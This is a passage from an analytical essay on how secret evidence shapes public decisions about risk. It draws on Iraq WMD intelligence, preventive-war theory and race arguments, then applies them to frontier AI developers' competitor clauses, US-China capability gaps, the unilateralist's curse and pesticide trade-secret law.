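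Supporters of the war argued that holding back would be more dangerous than acting. In an October 2002 speech that Payne quotes in *Deliberating Preventive War* (2005), President George W. Bush said the United States could not wait for final proof, which "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". Official inquiries later published much of the secret intelligence, so Iraq is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what officials withheld with what they said about it.

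### From informants to votes

As the evidence passed from raw reports to a classified estimate, a public summary, speeches and finally votes, some of the doubt disappeared at every step.

United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and little reliable information came out afterwards. Porter Goss and Jane Harman, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House intelligence committee, reviewed 19 volumes of the intelligence after the invasion. As Jamieson reports in *Justifying the War in Iraq* (2007), they called it "fragmentary and sporadic". They also complained that analysts had treated the lack of proof that Iraq had destroyed its old weapons as proof that it still had them. Most of the case for mobile germ laboratories came from one Iraqi engineer living in Germany, code-named Curveball. CIA officers could not question him until 2004, and he later admitted inventing the story.

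In September 2002, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of its 2004 report. They finished this one within weeks. The estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) state that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", but also that "We lack specific information on many key aspects". The committee found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", as Kerr reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). A citizen with a stolen copy of the classified estimate would therefore still have been misled, and would have needed the underlying reports to see how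 weak the case was.

The public got a shorter paper on 4 October, three days after the agencies completed the estimate. Work on it had started in May, months before the senators requested the estimate, so it was not simply a summary. But readers took it to be the agencies' case. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the 2004 report, examines how the two texts came to differ. An article reposted by Global Policy Forum gives some of the wording.

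| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | "we have little specific information" | Sentence left out |
| Purpose of aluminium tubes | Names the agencies that disagreed | "some" specialists disagreed |
| Delivery of germ weapons | No mention of the United States in this sentence | "potentially against the US Homeland" |

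Cutting "we assess" presents a judgment that could be wrong as a fact. The change to the passage about the tubes did more damage. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Readers of the public paper learned only that "some" specialists thought so, and could not tell that the dissenters included the people who knew most about centrifuges.

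The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* quotes the committee's conclusion that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". The need to protect secrets cannot explain these cuts, because the words "we judge" do not identify an informant, and knowing that American analysts disagreed about rockets would not have helped Iraq hide anything.

The White House released more of the estimate on 18 July 2003, when the government needed to defend itself. According to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006), this was ten days after Bush had allegedly authorised an aide to share similar information with the reporter Judith Miller. An appendix by the Parliament of Australia, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, underlines everything in the July release that was missing from the October paper. The CIA released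 its own version of the estimate in June 2004, but only 14 of the 93 pages had any text (National Security Archive, 2004).

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, described its information on Iraq's weapons in March 2002 as "sporadic and patchy". That September the government published a dossier with a foreword by Tony Blair, the prime minister, who wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also included a claim that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this referred to short-range battlefield munitions. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the intelligence, though not beyond them, and that readers may have thought the evidence was firmer than it was. Sir John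 Chilcot's inquiry was harsher, concluding in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

Some of the speeches came before the estimate that should have supported them. On 26 August 2002, before the senators had asked for an estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had weapons of mass destruction. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was more careful when he addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He mentioned the disagreement about the tubes and dropped a doubtful claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. But he also described the mobile laboratories in detail, and his listeners could not know that most of the detail came from a man whom the CIA had never met. The Senate committee later compared officials' speeches with the intelligence of the time and found no support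 for several specific claims, as Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

Congress authorised the war on 10 and 11 October 2002, about ten days after the agencies had finished the estimate. Members could read the classified text under guard, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. The House of Commons voted for war on 18 March 2003, by 412 to 149, and most of its members had seen only what the government had published.

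Investigators still disagree about motive. DeCosse, in *Authority, Lies, and War*, lists five explanations, including honest misreading, analysts' desire to please their superiors, and deliberate manipulation by policymakers, and thinks deliberate manipulation best fits the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) is more cautious, finding that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence on the agencies. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that the 2004 Senate report offered no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, and Butler found no deliberate distortion in Britain. The dispute matters for deciding whom to blame, but the public can be misled without anyone lying if each person who passes the intelligence along leaves out one qualification.

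### Five signs of a weak case

Jamieson, who studies political communication, argues that an attentive listener could have noticed the weakness from officials' own words. She describes five signs:

1. slips of the tongue that suggested doubt, or a decision already taken
2. shifting the burden of proof to Saddam
3. careful wording that reduced Bush's responsibility for the evidence
4. suggestions that conclusive evidence existed but had to stay secret
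5. admissions that the evidence was a patchwork

Her best evidence is the change in wording. In September 2002 Bush told the UN that Iraq had made several attempts to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon". Four months later he told Congress that, according to "our intelligence sources", Iraq had attempted to buy tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production". He now described only a possible use and attributed the claim to others. Meanwhile the administration had grown more certain of its conclusion. In February 2001 Powell had said that sanctions were working and that Iraq had no significant capability. On 29 August 2002 he told the BBC that nobody yet knew what Iraq's stocks were like, while Cheney repeated the same day that there was no doubt. Since the administration became more confident as its stated evidence got weaker, its confidence probably came from something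 other than that evidence.

Cheney admitted in a television interview in September 2002 that the government had only part of the evidence, perhaps 10, 20 or 30 per cent, and did not know how much. In the same interview he said the government knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium.

It is harder to draw a conclusion from the burden of proof. UN resolutions did oblige Iraq to account for its weapons, so a government with excellent evidence might also have said that the burden was on Saddam. The suspicious part was that he had no way to meet it. Ari Fleischer, the White House press secretary, said in December 2002 that if Iraq declared that it had weapons, it would be admitting that it had deceived the world, and that if it declared none, it would be deceiving the world again.

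Officials' verbal slips are weak evidence that they doubted their own claims. Bush once said "Iraq's legal—Iraq's illegal weapons programs", and Jamieson suggests that Bush may have been retreating from a claim he doubted. But officials talked about Iraq for hundreds of hours, and anyone who searches that much speech for slips will find some that seem to show doubt.

Listeners also can't learn much from a reference to secret evidence alone. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that "of course" the government had information it had not made public, which would have been true whether its case was strong or weak. Jamieson draws a better inference from the evidence that officials did reveal. They chose to publicise the tubes, and that claim soon began to lose credibility, so there was little reason to suppose that the secret evidence was stronger. This resembles the buyer's inference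 from a salesman's silence, but it fails if the best evidence came from an informant whom officials had to protect.

### Could the public have known?

Jamieson argues that Americans could have known before the war that the available evidence did not justify claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This is more modest than saying they could have known that Iraq had none. Many opponents of the war also assumed that Saddam was hiding something.

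Her argument still suffers from hindsight. She picked the statements after she knew the outcome, and she did not check whether the same signs appear when a government turns out to be right. A fairer test would be to give readers statements from several crises, with the names removed, and see whether they could pick out the weak cases.

Some people saw the weakness at the time. On 6 September 2002 Jonathan Landay of the Knight Ridder newspapers reported that the lack of hard evidence worried senior officials. In December the White House reporter Helen Thomas repeatedly asked Fleischer why the government did not present its evidence. UN inspectors, who were by then back in Iraq, visited a rocket factory and found 13,000 complete rockets made from the same kind of tube. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported on 27 January 2003 that the tubes were probably not for nuclear weapons, and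 DeCosse notes that Bush repeated the nuclear claim the next night. In March Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of mobile germ laboratories. In response to the nuclear inspectors, Cheney said their director was "frankly" wrong.

Jamieson's claim is therefore convincing for March 2003, when people with access to Iraq had publicly contradicted two of the main allegations. It is less convincing for October 2002, when Congress voted, because sceptics could then point to odd wording and missing proof but had no independent findings to challenge what people who had seen the file said. Payne observes that officials have large advantages in such debates, since their job titles give them credibility and only they have access to the classified information. The Bush administration had also promised, in its September 2002 national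 security strategy, that when it struck first "the reasons for our actions will be clear". Citizens who believed that promise were perhaps too trusting, but the officials who broke it are mainly at fault.

### How good the evidence must be

Under just war theory, the traditional account of when a war is morally permissible, a war must have a just cause and be declared by a rightful authority, among other things. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam thought we should ask how well grounded the beliefs behind the war are. He applied a principle that the philosopher Roderick Firth had put forward during the Vietnam War to preemptive war and regime change. Putnam answered the objection that nobody really knows anything in politics by arguing that knowledge does not require certainty. He also remarked that the people who raise this objection often claim an amazing amount of political knowledge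 at other times.

Putnam's friend Steven Wagner, also a philosopher, wanted a stricter safeguard. Wagner complained that just war theory treats the population, the nation and the few people who make the decision as separate, and so assumes an authoritarian picture of politics. He thought beliefs about whether a war is just should come from a source with no more interest in the matter than the general population has. Putnam agreed that nobody who stands to gain materially from a war more than most people do should decide on it. But he saw no general rule about what other interests the deciders may have, and he denied that the beliefs have to come from an agency separate from the government, unless that agency is civil society as a whole.

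The case of secret evidence supports Wagner's view here, because civil society as a whole cannot see the evidence. Some smaller group has to judge it, so that group's interests matter a great deal. The UN inspectors in 2003 came closest to what Wagner wanted. They had far less money than the American agencies and no satellites of their own, but they were right about the tubes.

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, tries to specify how strong the evidence for a preventive war must be. A preemptive war responds to an attack that is about to happen, whereas a preventive war aims to stop one that may be years away. Dipert argues that a preventive war can be permissible if a substantial threat exists, an unjustified attack will eventually come, and waiting would seriously increase the danger. On his account, leaders must also have strong,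 objective grounds for believing each of these things and good reason to think that their sources have usually been right.

Dipert estimated the required accuracy using computer simulations in which two players repeatedly choose whether to attack each other. Strategies that included preventive attacks often did better than simple retaliation. But when the share of preventive attacks that were mistaken rose much above 10 per cent, total destruction increased for both sides. He suggests a threshold of about 90 per cent accuracy, but admits that the result depends heavily on the losses and gains built into the simulation.

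If the 90 per cent applies to each of the four conditions separately, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Leaders would need to be more than 97 per cent sure of each condition to be 90 per cent sure of all four. A government has also fought too few preventive wars to know its own error rate, whereas a simulated player's error rate is known.

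Dipert thought it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, even if the belief was false, but he doubted that these weapons alone were enough of a threat to justify war. He wrote that the case about biological and nuclear weapons "almost certainly did not meet the epistemic threshold". He also argues that, unless delay is harmful, we should normally wait because information tends to improve with time. He does not apply this argument to Iraq, though it supported waiting there. In March 2003 information was improving every week because inspectors were in the country and reporting, and their presence made it harder for Iraq to build weapons.

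He also offers a test that outsiders can apply. If a government fails to persuade many like-minded countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, it has probably not met the threshold. He thought the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to pass. This seems too generous, because an ally's agreement adds little if the ally is relying on the same informants or on American assurances. Germany, whose intelligence service handled Curveball, opposed the war. When an interviewer asked why other allies had not reached the same conclusion, Cheney replied that many of them did not have the information Washington had, an answer that could be used to dismiss any amount of disagreement.

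Members of Parliament applied similar standards without putting numbers on them. Fabre (2024), in *Ours to question why*, finds wide agreement in recent British debates that a just war needs reliable evidence of a just cause. In March 2003 the Conservative MP Douglas Hogg said he would vote for war if there were "compelling evidence" that Iraq was giving such weapons to terrorists, but he saw none. Peter Bradley, who supported the war, argued that diplomacy had reached its limit, but noted that it was hard to establish whether the conditions for a just war existed. Fabre stresses that when Parliament votes for war, it authorises soldiers to kill on citizens' behalf. She thinks philosophers have done too little to help people who must decide while unsure of both the facts and the right principles. Secrecy makes this harder, because an MP who doubts the evidence cannot tell whether it is weak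 or whether he has not seen the strong part.

Hayward (2019), in *Three duties of epistemic diligence*, asks what scholars should do about claims they cannot check directly. Intelligence reports, he notes, are not open to peer review. He argues that academics have a duty to avoid being misled, a duty to keep others from being misled, and a collective duty to correct false accounts that people have already accepted. Even a non-expert can look for contradictions within a report, or between the report and other known facts. Checking for contradictions would have worked quite well on Iraq, where Cheney cited the testimony of Saddam's son-in-law, who had been dead since 1996, as a source for what Iraq was doing in 2002.

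Hayward's example, the Western case for removing Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, shows how the method can go wrong. He treats Assad's official 88.7 per cent of the vote in the 2014 election as an anomaly for the view that Assad had to be removed for the good of the Syrian people. But Assad's government ran that election during a civil war, and commentators had good reason to discount it. Someone who looks for anomalies in one side's story needs to examine the evidence for those anomalies just as critically.

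### When the doubters were wrong

Distrust can also be a mistake. From December 2021, American officials warned that Russia was preparing a large offensive against Ukraine, and in January the British government announced that Moscow planned to install a friendly regime in Kyiv. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* (Marleku, 2025) describes how both governments declassified intelligence almost as it came in, to counter Russian disinformation and persuade their allies. They released satellite pictures of Russian troops but very little about how they knew what the troops were for. In February 2022 a reporter asked for evidence that Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for war, and a State Department spokesman replied in effect that his statement was the evidence. France and Germany were sceptical, partly because they remembered Iraq, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

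Officials claimed to have evidence they could not reveal as conspicuously in 2022 as in 2002, so such claims, which Jamieson counts as a sign of a weak case, cannot separate good secret evidence from bad. A more useful difference was how easily others could check what officials said. The 2022 warnings concerned an event that everyone would see within weeks, and each week without an invasion would have embarrassed the governments that gave them. Private satellite companies could also photograph the Russian build-up. In 2002 officials claimed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and they could explain any failure to find them by saying that Iraq was good at hiding them.

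The United States was also asking for much less. It wanted its allies to prepare sanctions and help Ukraine defend itself, and if the warnings had been false, the result would have been some wasted money and embarrassment. Precautions can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than an invasion, so European governments that demanded Iraq-style proof in 2022 were applying a standard suited to starting a war.

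The success should not restore general trust in secret assessments. The same American government wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. The disclosures also failed to deter Russia, and Marleku considers their deterrent value uncertain, but they did weaken Russia's excuses and bring the allies together.

Distrust left over from Iraq did harm in Britain too. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the Commons voted against military action in Syria. David Cameron, the prime minister, told MPs that Iraq had "poisoned" the well of public opinion. UN investigators soon confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used. Whether or not bombing Syria would have been wise, the misleading summaries of 2002 had made people slower to believe later warnings, including true ones.

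### What carries over to other risks

A government at war has an unusually good reason for secrecy, because its enemy can act on what it discloses. If the United States had announced which building in Iraq it was watching, Saddam Hussein could have emptied it. Most evidence about technological risk concerns things that cannot react to disclosure. Physicists did not make nitrogen more flammable by discussing it, and a manufacturer does not make a chemical more toxic by publishing its test results. The remaining danger of disclosure is that rivals and attackers could use the details.

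Errors in evidence about a catastrophic risk also tend to be harder to discover later. The invasion of Iraq exposed the error because troops and inspectors could then search freely. The secret evidence had exaggerated a danger, and people usually survive to discover a false alarm. A company or government that imposes a catastrophic risk normally claims instead that its evidence shows the danger to be small. If that claim is wrong, people may not find out until the catastrophe happens. Such a decision-maker therefore has less reason than Bush or Blair had to fear that an inquiry will compare its evidence with its public statements.

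Iraqis bore most of the harm of the war. Well over 100,000 civilians died violently. They had no vote in Washington or London, and the dossiers were not written for them. A global catastrophe would also kill the decision-makers and their families, which gives them a motive the war's planners lacked to check the evidence. But they may also expect fame, money or power if the gamble succeeds, while most of the people they put at risk would get little or none of the benefit. Decision-makers who expect such rewards are not the disinterested source that Wagner asked for.

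## Secret estimates of rivals as a reason to take the risk

The claim that holding back would be more dangerous than taking the risk depends on what a less careful rival would do. The rival may hide its work, and whoever finds out about it may hide the findings, as governments did with their intelligence on Iraq.

### Comparing the two risks

Suppose a leading developer has one serious rival. Let *a* be the probability of catastrophe if the leader builds a dangerous system, and *b* the probability if the rival builds it. Let *q* now stand only for the chance that the rival gets there if the leader stops, so that the whole risk of stopping is *q* × *b*. Going ahead is the lesser risk only if

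*a* < *q* × *b*

Suppose *a* is 5 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent. If *q* is 0.8, stopping leaves a risk of 8 per cent, which is higher than the 5 per cent risk of going ahead. If *q* is 0.4, stopping leaves a risk of 4 per cent, which is lower. The two risks are equal when *q* is 0.5. Two people can therefore agree that the leader is twice as safe as its rival and still disagree about whether it should stop. The evidence that might settle their disagreement is usually secret.

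In the model, the rival gives up once the leader has succeeded. Suppose instead that the rival would still have a 50 per cent chance of building its own system. If *q* is 0.8 and the two dangers are independent, going ahead carries a total risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8 per cent, which is higher than the 8 per cent risk from stopping. Going ahead would be safer only if it cut the rival's chance from 80 per cent to below about 32 per cent. A developer that uses this argument has to explain how its own success would stop the rival.

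The model also treats the three numbers as fixed, but a leader that hurries raises *a*, and a rival that fears losing may drop its precautions and raise *b*. The model leaves out options between racing and stopping, such as going more slowly or asking governments to negotiate. It also leaves out the benefits of the technology and any ceiling on tolerable risk.

### The race against a German bomb

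The Manhattan Project began with a high estimate of *q*. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the physicists who joined the project had fled Hitler and feared that he would get the bomb first. For most of the war they knew very little about how far the Germans had got.

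In late 1943 the US Army set up a unit, code-named Alsos, to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a German colleague had left behind in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. German physicists had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The following April the unit found their last attempt, a small experimental reactor in a cellar under the village of Haigerloch.

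One set of captured papers could have been incomplete or planted, so it was reasonable to keep working through the winter. But the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Trinity test, which some feared had a small chance of igniting the atmosphere, took place in July. By then *q* was close to zero, so *q* × *b* was too, and the German danger could no longer justify the risk. Officials had other reasons to continue, above all the war with Japan. Those reasons may have been good enough, but they needed a separate argument.

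Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late in 1944 the team's head, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat left around Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. By his own later account, he agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues and to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. This secrecy kept his objection from people who had joined for the same reason. Some would probably have stayed anyway, since Rotblat recalled that many simply wanted to know whether the bomb would work.

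### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Within a year, the United States secretly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Parts of an alarming secret report on American defences leaked to the press, and the columnist Joseph Alsop printed even higher missile figures. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the coming "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

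President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no sign of a large Soviet force, though the planes had covered only part of the country. He withheld the photographs for a sound reason, to protect the flights. The public therefore heard the frightening estimates but not the main evidence against them. People who wanted more weapons had an obvious motive to leak those estimates.

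The estimates mostly concerned how many missiles Soviet factories could build, and readers easily mistook them for forecasts of how many the factories would build. The agencies also disagreed. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed far more of the country, a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the true number seems to have been about four.

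A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead. He released no photographs, so he corrected the public's estimate of a rival without exposing the source. Kennedy's administration had already begun a large missile build-up, encouraged by the earlier estimates, and continued it after the correction.

### Anthropic's competitor clause

Anthropic used to make a promise that depended only on its own risk. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise in February and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep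 up with OpenAI*, the pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it was not in the lead.

Anthropic's reason is the race argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

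In the July version, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It must then match their precautions, and delay if necessary.

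In these cases *q* × *b* is small, because the rivals are either far behind or careful. The public has more reason to worry about a third case, in which a rival is close and nobody knows how careful it is. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the less it knows about its rivals, the less the policy restricts it. But when the risks are compared, ignorance about rivals does not by itself favour going ahead. If *a* is 5 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, a developer that considers every value of *q* equally likely should expect the same risk from stopping as from going ahead.

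Anthropic also decides for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold, how long its lead is and how safe its competitors are, though outsiders may see some of the reasoning. If the company thinks the industry-wide risk is high, and defends its decision partly by citing the risk that other developers' models pose anyway, it has to compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected its judgment. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. The company may redact the comparison, but it has to disclose the redaction.

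*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who pushed for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop commitments that others did not share. The old promise was therefore weaker than many readers thought. Anthropic (2026) also said in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It has since done so. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

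Outsiders can hardly check even this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see when training begins. Its writer still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### What public measurements can replace

When companies and officials say a rival would go ahead, they usually mean China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger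 of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last.

Public tests can provide part of the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The results DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of about two months.

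Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), by contrast, describes a Stanford report that put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A small gap in scores can hide a long lag in development, because strong models all score near the top on an easy test. On one set of science questions, CAISI scored DeepSeek's model at 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78.

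CAISI had a good reason to keep that test private, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. Readers still have to trust a government agency measuring its own country's main competitor. It is somewhat reassuring that CAISI chose the tests before seeing the results and that Epoch's figure is similar.

Converting a gap in scores into a lag in months is also uncertain. The best models gain about 14 points a year on the index, according to Epoch AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points. At that pace, the gap would be about seven months, yet Epoch AI puts it at four. Progress comes in jumps as new models are released, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, so the estimate depends on how one matches the trailing model to earlier leading ones. But anyone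 can examine and debate this uncertainty, which nobody outside the government could do with the estimates of Soviet missiles.

Even a rough public estimate can rule out some claims. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, a six-week delay in America will not by itself give them the lead, though a year's delay might. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that the American lead is even larger than Amodei thinks. The estimate is less useful for judging claims about competition between American companies, which may be only weeks apart.

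Stopping may change *q*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the output of American models and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead more. These estimates rest on little evidence, but they give reason to doubt that a rival continues at the same speed whatever the leader does.

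Governments can also lower *q* without racing. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If he is right, restricting China's access to them is an alternative to taking a larger risk at home, although it may make an agreement with China harder to reach.

Public tests cannot measure models that nobody outside a company can use. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models in-house before release, and a secret government project would not appear in the figures. An overall index can also miss the capability that matters. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the new Chinese model significantly below the frontier on preliminary cyber tests, but that result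 is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology.

The most serious omission is *b*. A capability test shows how close a rival is, but not how carefully it trains its models, guards them or decides to release them. The rival holds most of the evidence about those precautions. A company normally has no spies, so its private knowledge of them may be little more than tests of released models and what new employees say. A developer that says its rivals are more dangerous but that it cannot publish the reasons may therefore have little evidence for the claim.

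In his remark about authoritarian states, Amodei fears what such a state would do with AI that worked, as well as an accident. Secret evidence can't settle how to weigh life under a dictatorship against a chance of extinction, because that is a moral question, as it was for Compton in 1942.

### When several developers judge alone

The race argument is more complicated with more than two developers. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member cares only about the common good, the group will take the step too often if each acts on its own judgment, because one member who underestimates the harm is enough.

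Suppose a project is too dangerous, and each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 65 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. A developer that finds that it alone judges a risk acceptable has a similar reason to doubt its estimate.

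The curse gives the race argument some support. If one developer judges correctly and stops, there is still a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will go ahead by mistake. So *q* can be well above zero even when every rival means well. With *a* at 5 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent, stopping is still the better choice when *q* is 0.34. But if each developer goes ahead for fear of the others' mistakes, the dangerous project is certain to proceed, even though most of them had judged it correctly.

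Pooling evidence can greatly reduce the danger. Suppose the developers' errors follow a bell curve, and that they average their five estimates and all act on the result. The typical error shrinks by a factor of √5, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If they instead reveal only their verdicts and follow the majority, they go wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong, which has a chance of about 0.9 per cent. Developers could therefore get most of the benefit without sharing their test results.

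They would have to accept the verdict, though. EA Forum lists a joint decision procedure, deliberation before acting and a norm of deferring to the group as possible remedies. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that would discourage members from acting alone. Its critics reply that lone action has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The objection has force for a scientist who publishes an unpopular finding, or for Rotblat, whose departure imposed no risk on anyone, but it has much less force for an act that could kill everyone.

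Pooling, like adding a second team of reviewers, helps only to the extent that errors are independent, so it cannot correct for a flaw in a test that all five developers use. The law also bars a company from handing classified results to a foreign competitor, and competition authorities may treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as a cartel.

Bostrom and his colleagues also assume that everyone in the group is altruistic. Real developers benefit when their rivals slow down, so each can suspect the others of exaggerating the danger to gain time, or of playing it down to protect a release. They will then believe only verdicts they can check, which requires seeing the evidence that each developer could keep secret under the vote.

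## Trade secrets in the law on hazardous products and frontier AI

An AI developer usually decides how much of its evidence to show rivals and the public. Makers of pesticides and industrial chemicals lost much of that freedom in the 1970s, when the US Congress decided that evidence of danger should be public even if it was commercially valuable. Courts in America and Europe have since worked out what such rules mean. The laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are much newer and let developers keep far more evidence secret.

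### Pesticide data and the Monsanto case

In the United States, a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit supporting test data before selling it. The leading case on who else may see the data is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. It sued to stop the EPA from publishing the data or using it to judge competitors' products.

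The original 1947 statute kept formulas secret and did not mention the disclosure of safety data. In 1972 Congress let companies mark parts of their submissions as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing them. The agency thought this covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies persuaded several courts that safety data could qualify too. As a result, the EPA could not publish much of the evidence behind its decisions. In 1978 Congress made all health, safety and environmental data available to the public on request, even if the data were trade secrets.

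The law still kept manufacturing and quality control processes secret, along with some details of the inert ingredients that dissolve or dilute the active one. The head of the EPA could disclose these if necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. The agency also could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted the data agreed.

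Monsanto relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The trial court agreed with the company and saw little value in publication. It thought the EPA's approval and the product label gave people all the assurance they needed, which would mean that nobody outside a regulator ever needs to see evidence of danger.

The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. But whether disclosure "took" them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, and the answer varied with the date:

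- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law promised no secrecy, so disclosing data from that time was not a taking.
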